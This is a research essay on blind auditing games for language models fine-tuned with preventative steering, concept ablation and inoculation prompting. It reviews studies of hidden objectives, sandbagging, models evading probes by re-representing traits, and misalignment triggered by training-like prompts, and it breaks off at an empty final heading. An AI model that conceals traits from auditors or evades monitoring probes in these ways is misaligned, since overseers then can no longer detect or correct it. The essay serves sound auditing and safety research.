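# Blind auditing games for models trained with preventative steering and other activation-space interventions

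## The question and the background it needs

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden flaw, and a second team examines the model and tries to name the flaw without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the flaw, the organisers can score the second team's answer. Preventative steering is a way of fine-tuning a model on data that would otherwise teach it a bad trait. During training, developers add to the model's internal activity a fixed list of numbers that produces the trait, and they remove this addition before anyone uses the model. The usual explanation is that the added numbers already supply the trait, so training shifts the model itself less towards it.

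Developers can have ordinary reasons to want such a method. *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, an Anthropic Fellows Program post by the team that developed the method, describes teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 1,000 facts from after its training data ends. Plain fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model more prone to hallucinate, or make things up. When the team used preventative steering against hallucination during training, the model's hallucination score returned to its original level of about 20 out of 100, and the model still got 79% of the new facts right.

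A developer with those results might well release the model. But the score is an average over 200 answers to 20 questions. We would expect the same score whether the training kept the extra tendency out of the model or the tendency is there and those 20 questions failed to bring it out.

Some evidence supports this worry. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 4,681 malicious answers. It scored 91.7 out of 100 for "evil" without protection and 33.3 with preventative steering. The team trained and tested both versions under the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) "You are an LLM chatbot.", then repeated the test with Qwen's default system prompt. The unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points, while the steered model's fell from 33.3 to 4.8. Someone who tested the steered model only under the default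 prompt would have thought it nearly clean, but under the training prompt three in ten of its answers scored 50 or more. With much stronger steering, the model gave almost no evil answers under either prompt, but it also failed to learn a harmless habit, writing in capitals, from the same data.

### Activations, directions and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which the next layer uses as input. A direction, or vector, is a fixed list of numbers of the same length. Researchers can measure how far an activation points along a direction. In activation steering, they multiply the direction by a number, called the dose, add the result to the activation, and see how the model's text changes.

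To get a direction for a trait such as "evil", Grant and colleagues have the model answer a set of questions twice, first with instructions to be evil and then with an instruction to be helpful. A second model grades the answers, and they keep the pairs in which the first answer is clearly evil and the second is not. They average the activations over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the trait vector, which much of the literature calls a persona vector.

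A model computes new activations for each piece of text, but its weights are numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Training adjusts the weights, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most of the relevant experiments use low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices that the researchers train while keeping the original weights frozen. This takes little compute, and one of the runs on evil answers took about 15 minutes on a single processor. Short runs matter for an auditing game because it requires many models.

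Developers apply preventative steering during fine-tuning. In the experiment above, the team added the evil vector at one layer, at every token, with a dose of 2, while training the adapters, and removed it afterwards. Two related methods come up often. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), developers remove chosen directions from the activations during training but not at deployment. In inoculation prompting, they ask for the bad trait in the training prompts, without intervening on the activations, and drop the request after training.

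### Flawed models and the people who audit them

An audit can be scored only if someone already knows what the model's flaw is. Researchers therefore train models to have a known flaw and call them model organisms, after the species biologists study in the laboratory. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an earlier game in which four human teams had searched for a hidden objective. A hidden objective is an aim or behaviour that training has implanted and that the model does not disclose when asked. This model's objective was to exploit errors in the reward model, the automatic grader that developers use in training. The team trained the model organism first on invented documents describing 52 such errors, then to prefer answers that exploited them, and finally not to reveal the objective. After the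 last step, automated questioners almost never got it to reveal the objective.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability tools work on a model organism depends strongly on how it was trained, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) leaves open whether success with implanted flaws carries over to flaws that arise on their own. Both cautions matter more than usual here because preventative steering is itself a training method. If an auditor finds nothing in a steered model, the model may lack the trait, or the training method may happen to defeat the auditor's tools.

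The red team trains the models and knows the answer, and the blue team audits them. The UK's AI Security Institute took this arrangement from cybersecurity for a game about sandbagging, which means hiding one's true abilities in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee held both teams to the rules and the red team mixed in decoys, models that did not sandbag but might have odd habits meant to attract suspicion. Decoys make it possible to report both a detection rate, which is the share of models with a surviving hidden objective that the auditors identify, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of decoys that they wrongly flag.

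An auditor can often report a hidden quirk in a model that has none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a language-model auditor read a model's answers, with no list of candidate flaws, and either described the hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. On an ordinary Llama model with no implanted quirk, under a prompt that asked directly, it correctly concluded that there was none in 8% of attempts. In most of the other attempts, it invented an aim of maximising user engagement. Under two other prompts, it was right about half the time. The auditor was only partly blind, because the researchers had used the true answer to choose which training checkpoints of some models it would see.

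Auditors have two broad kinds of tool. Black-box tools use only the model's text. For example, an auditor might chat with the model, or write the first words of its reply and let it continue. White-box tools read or change the model's activations or weights. They include steering and the activation oracle, a second language model trained to answer plain questions about what an activation contains. Because preventative steering intervenes on activations, it might disturb the readings of white-box tools in particular.

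Human audits are slow (the sandbagging game allowed 240 person-hours for its five final models), so many recent studies use an investigator agent, a language model that plans and carries out the audit by itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built one and tested it on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the target, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time to see how much each tool helped. After a fixed amount of work, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them matched the truth. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Its success rate would be lower if it could submit only one guess.

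Researchers use language-model judges both to decide whether an auditor's guess is right, as in AuditBench, and to grade a model's answers for a trait. Scores such as 33.3 and 4.8 come from the second use, in which GPT-4.1-mini grades each answer from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. Grant and colleagues checked this judge against others. Five set-ups ranked the trained models in nearly the same order, but the absolute scores differed, and GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient of the four models they compared. When Llama-3.3-70B regraded a much larger set of answers, some models with middling scores came out as much as 31.9 points higher. Comparisons under one judge are therefore fairly safe, but a threshold such as "below 5 counts as clean" means little unless the judge is specified.

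### Why a blind game suits this method

Once a developer has used a trait vector in training, the obvious white-box check is to measure the finished model's activations along the same vector. In the experiment on evil answers, that check would have been misleading. After the vector was removed, the steered model's activations pointed less along the evil direction than the original model's did, so the steered model would have appeared safer, even though it gave evil answers three times in ten.

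Some safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as an independent test of the finished model. They fear that training on a model's internals will do little to improve its behaviour and will make interpretability tools less reliable. Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, takes this fear seriously but thinks nobody yet knows which tools such training breaks, or how badly. He expects less trouble where the model has an acceptable alternative to learn, because training then doesn't push it to work around the intervention. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, names both preventative steering and concept ablation among its inspirations and calls the conflict with independent testing a real tension. It suggests training with one set of techniques and testing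 with another, but concedes that this remains hypothetical.

A blind game would apply that suggestion. The red team knows which models still have the trait, so it can tell when the blue team has missed it. The blue team has neither the trait's name nor its vector, so it cannot tune its search to them and has to rely on methods that an outside auditor could also use on an unfamiliar model.

A developer who steered against "evil" could tell the auditors to look for it, so keeping them blind is arguably artificial. An informed search is surely better for that one trait, and the developer can run one as well. But an informed search tends to reuse the questions and the vector that shaped the training, and in the case above those checks gave results that were too favourable. It also doesn't show how well the auditors would detect a trait that nobody had thought to name.

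### The missing game

Searches of preprints, the web and the news up to December 2026 found no published blind auditing game that used a model trained with preventative steering, though several studies come close. The AuditBench models vary in how each behaviour was implanted and how they were trained not to confess it, but none was trained with steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applies steering to AuditBench models, but as a tool for the auditor. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to audit existing open models. These have no implanted flaw, so there is no answer key for checking the audit, and the paper leaves to future work whether its findings hold after fine-tuning.

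*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is the closest work on the training side. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. When the researchers trained a model against a fixed probe, the model could appear to fully satisfy the training objective while still complying with harmful requests. New probes fitted from scratch after training still detected the harmfulness. That is encouraging for auditors, but the people fitting the new probes knew which property to look for.

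In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing the worry about hidden traits. They found that models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data. They tested three remedies, which were mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, but they did not test steering.

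A design for the missing game therefore has to take its parts from this related work, and whether the game would be worth running depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Is there anything to find? If preventative steering simply keeps a trait out, the auditors have nothing to detect and the game can only count false alarms. The drop from 33.3 to 4.8 under a changed prompt suggests that something can remain, at least at moderate doses, for one trait in one small model.
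2. Can the organisers keep the auditors from knowing the directions? The recipe for a trait vector is public, and anyone who has the model and can guess the trait's name can compute a close substitute. Withholding the file that contains the vector may achieve very little.
3. What score would mean something? Taylor and colleagues had ten models and a single blue team, and state plainly that they can offer no statistical guarantees. A clean audit is reassuring only to the extent that the same auditors, with the same tools, have caught surviving traits in comparable models and left the decoys alone.

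## How preventative steering and concept ablation change what a model learns

Whether auditors would find anything in a steered model depends on how the added vector affects the weights during training. With both preventative steering and concept ablation, the model still learns to predict the next token of the training text. But both methods change the activations it uses to make that prediction, which changes what the weights have to contribute.

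### From prompts to a vector

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used both methods as baselines for their own method and described them in detail. For preventative steering, GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other asking for its opposite. It also wrote 50 questions likely to bring out the trait. Before training, the model answered every question ten times under each prompt, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The team kept a pair of answers only if the one from the trait prompt scored at least 50 for the trait, the one from the opposite prompt scored below 50, and both scored at least 50 for coherence.

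For each answer they kept, they averaged the activations at one layer over the tokens of the answer. They then averaged over answers and subtracted:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The final trait vector is the mean of the five differences, one for each pair of prompts. During fine-tuning, every time the model processes text, the activation h at the chosen layer becomes

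h + εv

at every token, where ε is the dose. The later layers make their prediction from this shifted activation. Training adjusts only the adapter weights, while v and the original weights stay fixed. At deployment the developers stop adding v.

Teams differ in how they build and apply steering vectors, which matters when comparing results. Grant and colleagues contrast "evil" with a neutral instruction to be helpful, while Riché and colleagues contrast the trait with its opposite, so the two recipes may not produce the same vector. Grant and colleagues steer at one layer, after the 20th of the model's 28 blocks, while the team that developed the method steered at all layers in its follow-up experiments. A dose of 2 in one study is therefore not on the same scale as a dose of 1.25 in another.

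The recipe also depends on the model showing the trait when asked. The judge found none of the 1,000 answers from Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, evil, because nearly all were refusals. The vector that Grant and colleagues extracted from these answers separated refusals from ordinary answers, and steering with it gave no protection. They got a working vector only by running Qwen3-4B on evil answers that another model had written. Riché and colleagues had similar trouble with traits that prompts could not bring out, so they used the 100 pairs of answers with the largest gap in trait score.

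### Concept ablation

CAFT takes something away where preventative steering adds something. Developers choose a few directions that stand for the unwanted concept and make them the columns of a matrix Q, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another. During fine-tuning, the activation h becomes

h − QQᵀh

Here Qᵀh measures how far h points along each chosen direction, and multiplying by Q rebuilds that part of h, which the formula then subtracts. For example, if the activation were (3, 4) and the chosen direction were the first axis, the result would be (0, 4).

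The deletion affects both the forward and backward passes. Training works backwards from the prediction error to find how each activation should have differed, then changes the weights accordingly. Because the projection is part of the computation, it also removes the part of this signal that lies along the chosen directions. The earlier layers therefore receive no signal from that point to write more or less of the concept.

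In the original method, developers choose the directions by comparing the model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the task. They break the differences into components, and a person or another model reads the passages on which each component is most active and picks out those that match the unwanted concept. Riché and colleagues saw that some components would express the wanted trait, since the model learns that from the task too. They therefore compared the original model with a copy carrying an adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. At each of three layers, they took the top five components, had a language model read the 20 passages that activated each one most, and deleted those it scored at 70 or more for relevance.

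A direction may also carry information that the model needs for the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes changing the weight updates instead, partly so that the concept stays available to the model during training. The chosen directions may also miss part of what the model is learning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether ablation at a middle layer would remove the telltale bias that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves in a model's activations. The bias shrank modestly but remained substantial in every model. In Riché and colleagues' comparison across nine set-ups, preventative steering was among the better existing methods on average, but CAFT was not.

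### Putting a detector into the loss

A developer could instead penalise the trait directly, by training a probe to read it from the activations and adding the probe's score to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × probe score

where λ sets how much the score counts. Training now rewards the model for lowering the score. Dropping the trait would lower it, but so would representing the trait in a form that the probe does not read. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites earlier work in which models under reinforcement learning learned to evade standard linear probes, though some other probe designs held up. This is the main reason that training of this kind has, as *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* concedes, a very bad reputation among safety researchers.

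Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, give a detailed example of such a penalty succeeding and then failing. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They first found 20 internal features that could both cause the misbehaviour in an aligned model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, with a penalty that applied only when these features moved past their original levels in the direction associated with misalignment, and that grew with the square of that movement. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent.

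Those figures come from a single pass through the data. With more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. When the researchers copied the original model's activations into the misaligned model at the penalised layer, the misalignment vanished, so it was already represented at that layer. A new search there found other features that could steer the behaviour to some extent. The researchers concluded that the earlier layers had learned to represent the misalignment without relying on the 20 penalised features.

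Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report that their method achieves a better trade-off than preventative steering across six kinds of training data. The relapse experiment tested only their own method, so it doesn't show whether preventative steering would last longer under extended training.

### A one-number illustration

Some invented arithmetic shows why the three approaches might behave differently. Suppose that a trait is a single number, that fitting the training data takes a total trait level of 3, and that the weights supply an amount w, which starts at 0. Steering supplies ε. Training then minimises

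(w + ε − 3)²

and the minimum lies at w = 3 − ε. Without steering, w climbs to 3. A dose of 2 leaves the weights to learn the remaining 1, and a dose of 3 leaves w at 0. A dose of 5 pushes w to −2, because the weights have to cancel the excess. Since ε is gone at deployment, w is the trait level that users meet.

The final value of w doesn't depend on its starting value. If the model had already learned the trait and began at w = 3, training with a steering dose of 3 would still bring w to 0. Ablation, by contrast, deletes the whole quantity during training, so in this setting w has no effect on the error and stays at its starting value. Ablation would therefore stop the model from learning a new trait but wouldn't remove one it had already learned.

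Suppose the weights can supply the trait by two routes, w and u, and the probe reads only w. With the penalty, training minimises (w + u − 3)² + λw². The best solution is w = 0 and u = 3, so the probe reads zero although the model has the full trait. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs look a lot like this. Under steering, the error is (w + u + ε − 3)², which depends only on the sum of w and u, so the model gains nothing by moving the trait from one route to the other.

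This is a reason to hope steering hides less than a penalty does. But the arithmetic assumes that the vector perfectly replaces what the weights would otherwise learn, and that one value of w works for every prompt. The experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

### How much of the trait steering keeps out

Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers of two severities, medium and heavy, to the same questions. Asked how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, the medium answer recommends exploiting the person's emotional vulnerabilities, while the heavy one recommends gaslighting, isolation and threats. On the medium data, the "evil" score was 34.3 without any intervention and 1.3 with steering at a strength of 2. On the heavy data, the same steering strength lowered the score from 91.7 to 33.3. With steering, the score levelled off early in training,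 whereas with inoculation prompting it rose slowly throughout.

The protection depended on using the right vector. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the unprotected score, and a vector for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, left 95%. This counts against the explanation that the model simply ties whatever it learns to the presence of the vector and stops showing it once the vector is removed, because then any conspicuous vector should have worked. Protection across traits was asymmetric, though. The evil vector at a dose of 5 cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 in a model trained on sycophantic answers, but the sycophancy vector at the same dose left the evil score at 81.4.

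Steering also removed a trait the model already had. The team took a model scoring 91.7 for evil and trained it further on the same heavy data. With steering at a dose of 2, its score ended 61 points below that of a copy given the same extra training without steering, and at a dose of 9 it ended 88.4 points below. Inoculation prompts hardly changed the score. At each dose the team tried on both this model and a fresh one, the amount steering removed was within 2.8 points of the amount it kept out of the fresh model, much as expected from the arithmetic.

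To measure how much the intervention also suppresses harmless learning, the team rewrote the strongly malicious answers in capital letters. Ideally, a protected model would learn to write in capitals without becoming malicious.

| Dose | "Evil" score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
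| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

No dose in the table removes nearly all of the malice while keeping most of the capitals. At a dose of 2, about a third of the malice and somewhat over half of the capitals remain. From 3 upwards, the model learns little of either. A developer who needs the model to learn something from its data is therefore pushed towards moderate doses, which still leave a good deal for an auditor to find in this model.

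A low score can also come from a broken model. At doses of 100 or more, the trained models scored 0.3 or less for evil but produced gibberish.

The results vary widely between traits and models. Steering completely blocked talking like a pirate, answering in Spanish and writing in capitals. Sycophancy fell from 94.2 to 37.1, but hallucination fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, even at a dose of 9. Three other models trained on the heavy evil data scored just over 90 without steering, and 42.2, 55.8 and 62.5 with doses chosen to limit the damage to harmless learning.

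### The gradient and what it leaves unexplained

To see why steering works, Grant and colleagues looked at the training signal. For any activation, one can calculate the small change that would most reduce the prediction error, and training tends to move the weights in a way that produces a similar change. The team measured the cosine between this change and the evil vector, which is positive when training pushes the activations towards evil and negative when it pushes them away. Before any training on the heavy data, the average was +0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the vector added.

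This is the change of sign expected from the arithmetic when the steering is stronger than the shift the data would cause. Steering with a random vector also made the model shift in the opposite direction to the vector, but the data were not moving the model along that vector, so there was nothing useful to reverse.

The team then forced the sign of the training signal's component along the evil vector, and found that this component can produce the trait or prevent it. They trained the model on the heavy data for one pass without steering, altering the signal at every layer. The model scored 90.0 for evil with the signal unaltered, 0.5 when the component was forced to point away from the trait, and 96.1 when it was forced towards the trait. On harmless data, forcing it towards the trait raised the score from 0 to 97.7 but greatly reduced coherence. Forcing a random direction had little effect.

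The model can learn the trait without that push, however. When the team turned steering off and deleted the component along the evil vector, the model's trait score still reached 89.6. If steering protected a model only by cancelling the pull along that direction, this deletion should have protected it too. Deleting the component while steering was on raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. This weakened the protection, but the score stayed far below 90, so much of the protection must come from other changes in the training signal. The team calculated that at most about 8% of steering's effect on the signal, in squared magnitude, lies along the evil vector.

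The usual explanation, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats, also fits poorly with the prediction errors. If the vector supplies what the model would otherwise learn from the data, adding it should make the evil answers easier to predict. It does at low doses, and the prediction error is smallest at a dose of about 0.75, close to where the sign of the push changes. In the one-number picture, the weights would then have nothing left to learn, yet the model trained at a dose of 1 still scored 63.3. Protection kept improving at doses well above 1, where the vector makes the training text harder to predict. At a dose of 2, it raised the error about as much as a random vector did. Inoculation prompts do lower the error, so the usual explanation fits them better than it fits steering.

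The one-number picture also fails to explain the steered model's low reading along the evil direction after training. Its reading was 7.0 units below the original model's, while the unprotected model's was 5.7 units above. In the illustration's terms, w has fallen below zero, yet part of the trait remains. Something other than this direction seems to carry the trait, like the unread route u. This may be because the vector adds the same amount at every token, so the weights could cancel that constant excess everywhere and still learn the malicious content where the text calls for it. The study did not test this explanation. Unlike a probe penalty, steering does not directly reward a misleading reading, but it might mislead an auditor who has the evil vector in much the same way.

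The steered weights also still face a push towards evil when the vector is removed. Measured without the vector, this push grew from +0.0122 to +0.0308 over the course of training. We expect such a model to pick up the trait readily if it is later fine-tuned on similar data without steering.

The sign change is useful but unreliable for predicting success. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector strongly reversed the push and still gave almost no protection.

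### The prompt at evaluation

When Grant and colleagues replaced the training system prompt with Qwen's default, the score of the model steered with the evil vector fell from 33.3 to 4.8. Their control runs make this drop look more significant. A model steered with a random vector lost only 5.3 points, about as little as the unprotected model. A model protected by inoculation prompts behaved like the one steered with the evil vector, falling from 31.6 to 1.2.

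The team concludes that both defences are partly tied to the training context. Every training example carried the same system prompt, and the trait that got past the defence seems to have become tied to that prompt, whereas the unprotected model became evil with or without it. A single value of w for all prompts is therefore inaccurate here. The deflationary explanation that the random vectors seemed to rule out is partly right, with the system prompt as the cue.

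The test covered two system prompts, one model and one trait, so it is hard to tell how widely this result applies. At a dose of 9, the score was already near zero under the training prompt, so the comparison provides little evidence about strong steering.

### New facts and harmless data

In follow-up experiments, the method's developers tested whether steering could help when the training data contain nothing bad. A model trained to state facts it has never seen might learn only those facts, or it might start stating things it is unsure of. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20 rewordings of each fact and tested it on new rewordings. A steering dose of 1.25 brought hallucination back to its original level but lowered accuracy from 93% to 79%.

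That 14-point loss is the same kind of harm as the lost capitals, but milder. Training the model normally and steering against hallucination only during use did more damage. Reaching the same hallucination level that way lowered accuracy to 37% and also damaged the model's general knowledge.

The follow-up's success is puzzling because Grant and colleagues failed with the same trait on the same model. The follow-up trained on true facts, so the model's tendency to make things up was a side effect, while Grant and colleagues trained on hallucinated answers. The follow-up also steered at every layer instead of one. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

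The developers then steered during training on data that would not have caused the trait even without steering. They used correct medical answers in one run and the model's own answers in another. The evil score was already near zero and stayed there. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the original model shows to some degree, fell to about zero, as would be expected when the steering is stronger than needed to offset the data's effect. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed.

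That is reassuring about general knowledge, but it means that steering on harmless data still changes how a model behaves. An auditor who compared such a model with its original would find a real difference and might well report a hidden flaw that isn't there.

### Traits in plain view

In these steering experiments, the models learned to give malicious, flattering or inaccurate answers, but nobody trained them to deny having these traits. It is unclear how well steering would work on a concealed trait, because the vector is computed from answers in which a judge can see the trait. If a model hides a trait even when prompted to show it, this procedure may produce a vector for hiding the trait, as it produced one for refusing in Qwen3-4B.

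Goals are even further from what has been tested. An objective such as exploiting the errors of a reward model consists partly of beliefs about what those errors are, and it leads to different behaviour in different tasks. It is an open question whether adding one fixed vector at every token during training could substitute for both the beliefs and the behaviour. The experiments with new facts come closest because they involve knowledge, but in those the developers wanted the model to keep the knowledge and used steering only to prevent a side effect.

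The evaluators also knew in advance which trait they were testing for, so they wrote questions to bring it out and gave the judge a rubric describing it. Riché and colleagues did use an automated investigator to look for misbehaviour in some of their models, but they told it which trait to look for, and none of those models had been trained with preventative steering.

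## Whether a trait is removed, hidden behind triggers or merely weakened

A steered model with a low trait score could be in any of at least four states, and only one of them would justify a clean audit. The four categories below are a proposal, not an established scheme. Identifying any of them requires a comparison model that learned the same task without the trait. Riché and colleagues trained such models on versions of their data that showed only the wanted behaviour. Developers seldom have such data, because if they did, they would not need to steer, but a red team that writes its own training data can also write a clean version.

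- The trait is removed if the model shows no more of it than the comparison model does, whatever the prompt, and takes as much further training to acquire it. No single test can establish this. It is what remains when the tests for the other three states find nothing.
- The trait is weakened if the model scores low on every prompt but regains the trait with less further training than the comparison model needs. The test is to fine-tune both models on the same few bad examples and compare how fast their scores rise.
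- The trait is conditional if the model scores low on ordinary prompts and high on prompts that contain certain cues. The test is to ask the same questions with and without the cues.
- The trait has moved if the model still behaves badly although its activations no longer point along the trait vector. The test is to compare the reading along the vector with the behaviour, then compute a new vector from the finished model's own bad answers and see whether the two differ.

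A model can be in more than one of these states, since "conditional" describes when the trait appears and "moved" describes how the model represents it. Grant and colleagues steered one model against "evil" at a dose of 2, and it seems to be in both states because its remaining malice depended on the system prompt and did not show up in measurements along the trait vector.

### Traits and objectives

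These tests work best for a trait, which is a way of responding that a judge can recognise in a single answer. A hidden objective spans different situations, so one answer rarely reveals it. An auditor has to notice that several odd behaviours, each with an innocent explanation, all serve the same objective.

Removing a trait can leave the objective behind it in place. Suppose a model's objective is to get high marks from an automatic grader, and it has learned that flattery earns them. Steering against sycophancy might stop the flattery without changing the objective, and the model might then pad its answers or do whatever else the grader rewards. A sycophancy test would correctly show that the trait was gone but would not detect the objective.

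Emergent misalignment falls between simple traits and concealed objectives. It appears in conversations that have nothing to do with the training data, as an objective would, but researchers detect it one answer at a time and do not train the models to conceal it. Most of the evidence on hidden triggers concerns emergent misalignment or simple traits. Extrapolating from it to concealed objectives is probably optimistic, because a model that also denies its aim gives an auditor less evidence.

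### Misaligned only when the prompt looks like training

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and insecure code. In the insecure examples, the assistant writes code with security holes that nobody asked for and gives no warning. The team asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each from at least three training runs per mixture. They asked the questions both without a system prompt and with one telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. That prompt contains nothing harmful, but it resembles the coding examples.

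| Share of misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o trained on data with 20% insecure code would pass the standard questions but misbehave in more than a fifth of its answers once the format changed. More than quadrupling the share of insecure code raised that rate by only 2.7 points. Individual questions also showed odd patterns that are lost in the averages. When the team offered GPT-4o one wish, misalignment under the coding prompt was higher at some intermediate mixtures than at larger shares of insecure code. An auditor with only a few questions could easily misjudge which of two models was worse.

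The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the team mixed harmless recipes with fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. Models trained on these mixtures gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. It matched the original model on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

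Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than these mixtures but left some misalignment. The team trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions. This was about ten times the rate without the prompt. An auditor would need several hundred answers under the coding prompt to have a good chance of seeing a misaligned one.

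### When the inoculation prompt becomes the cue

Of the methods in the study, inoculation prompting is the most similar to preventative steering, and its triggers were the strangest. The team mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for an unusual answer format. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt requested that format.

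The team then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and set aside one failed run. With no system prompt, most of the other nine seldom or never gave the name. When the team restored the inoculation prompt, nearly all answers included the name, so under that prompt the protected models gave it far more often than the unprotected ones.

The original prompt brought the persona back, and so did its opposite. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced Hitler's name at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did too, but among models that differed only in their random training seed, some never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. With another inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, the persona came back only under prompts very close to the original.

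The same thing happened when the team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models later gave misaligned answers even under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and models trained on secure code did not.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar failure with an invented token in place of an ordinary phrase. The researchers taught a model to associate the token with unsafe behaviour, then included it in the prompts while fine-tuning on risky advice. Afterwards, prompts that negated the token's message or replaced it with English synonyms often brought out misaligned answers, though the strength of this effect varied widely between runs. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rate of misaligned answers was the same, close to zero,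 for all the prompts compared, so the cues had an effect only after that training.

Triggers were weaker in two of three models when the training answers came from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 or by Qwen3-32B. Under the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The benign and opposite prompts no longer had any effect when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also weakened triggers in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. In both of those models, triggers grew stronger as the training answers became less predictable to the model. The same might happen with preventative steering, which makes the training text harder to predict at protective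 doses, but this is only a guess because Dubiński and colleagues did not test steering.

### Conditionalisation without any inoculation

A trigger can be unrelated to the trait. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Riché and Warncke call a behaviour conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is much stronger with that pattern than across varied prompts without it. Any regular feature of the training prompts could become the trigger, including a fixed system prompt. If evaluators test the model without that feature, the behaviour weakens, and they may credit the drop to the protection they were studying.

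Riché and Warncke looked for conditionalisation in seven set-ups taken from earlier papers on inoculation prompting. In some of them, an irrelevant sentence in the training prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, suppressed traits it didn't mention. Training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under "You are a helpful assistant." was enough to reduce emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code and on examples of gaming an evaluation. But in a set-up that taught Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise better. Each result came from a single training run, and Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the apparent benefit of inoculation came from conditionalisation.

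They also tried rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times so that no fixed phrase could become the cue. This often restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups the unwanted trait came back too. On insecure code, rewording eliminated the protection entirely, so at least there, the apparent protection seems to have depended on the fixed wording.

Grant and colleagues found related behaviour when they trained on evil answers written in capitals. A single fixed prompt that asked only for capitals, without mentioning malice, cut the evil score to 18% of its unprotected level. With a different training recipe, the same prompt cut it only to 79%. A developer could therefore see a trait largely disappear after an unrelated intervention, and a small change to the recipe could bring most of it back.

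### Steering and ablation across nine set-ups

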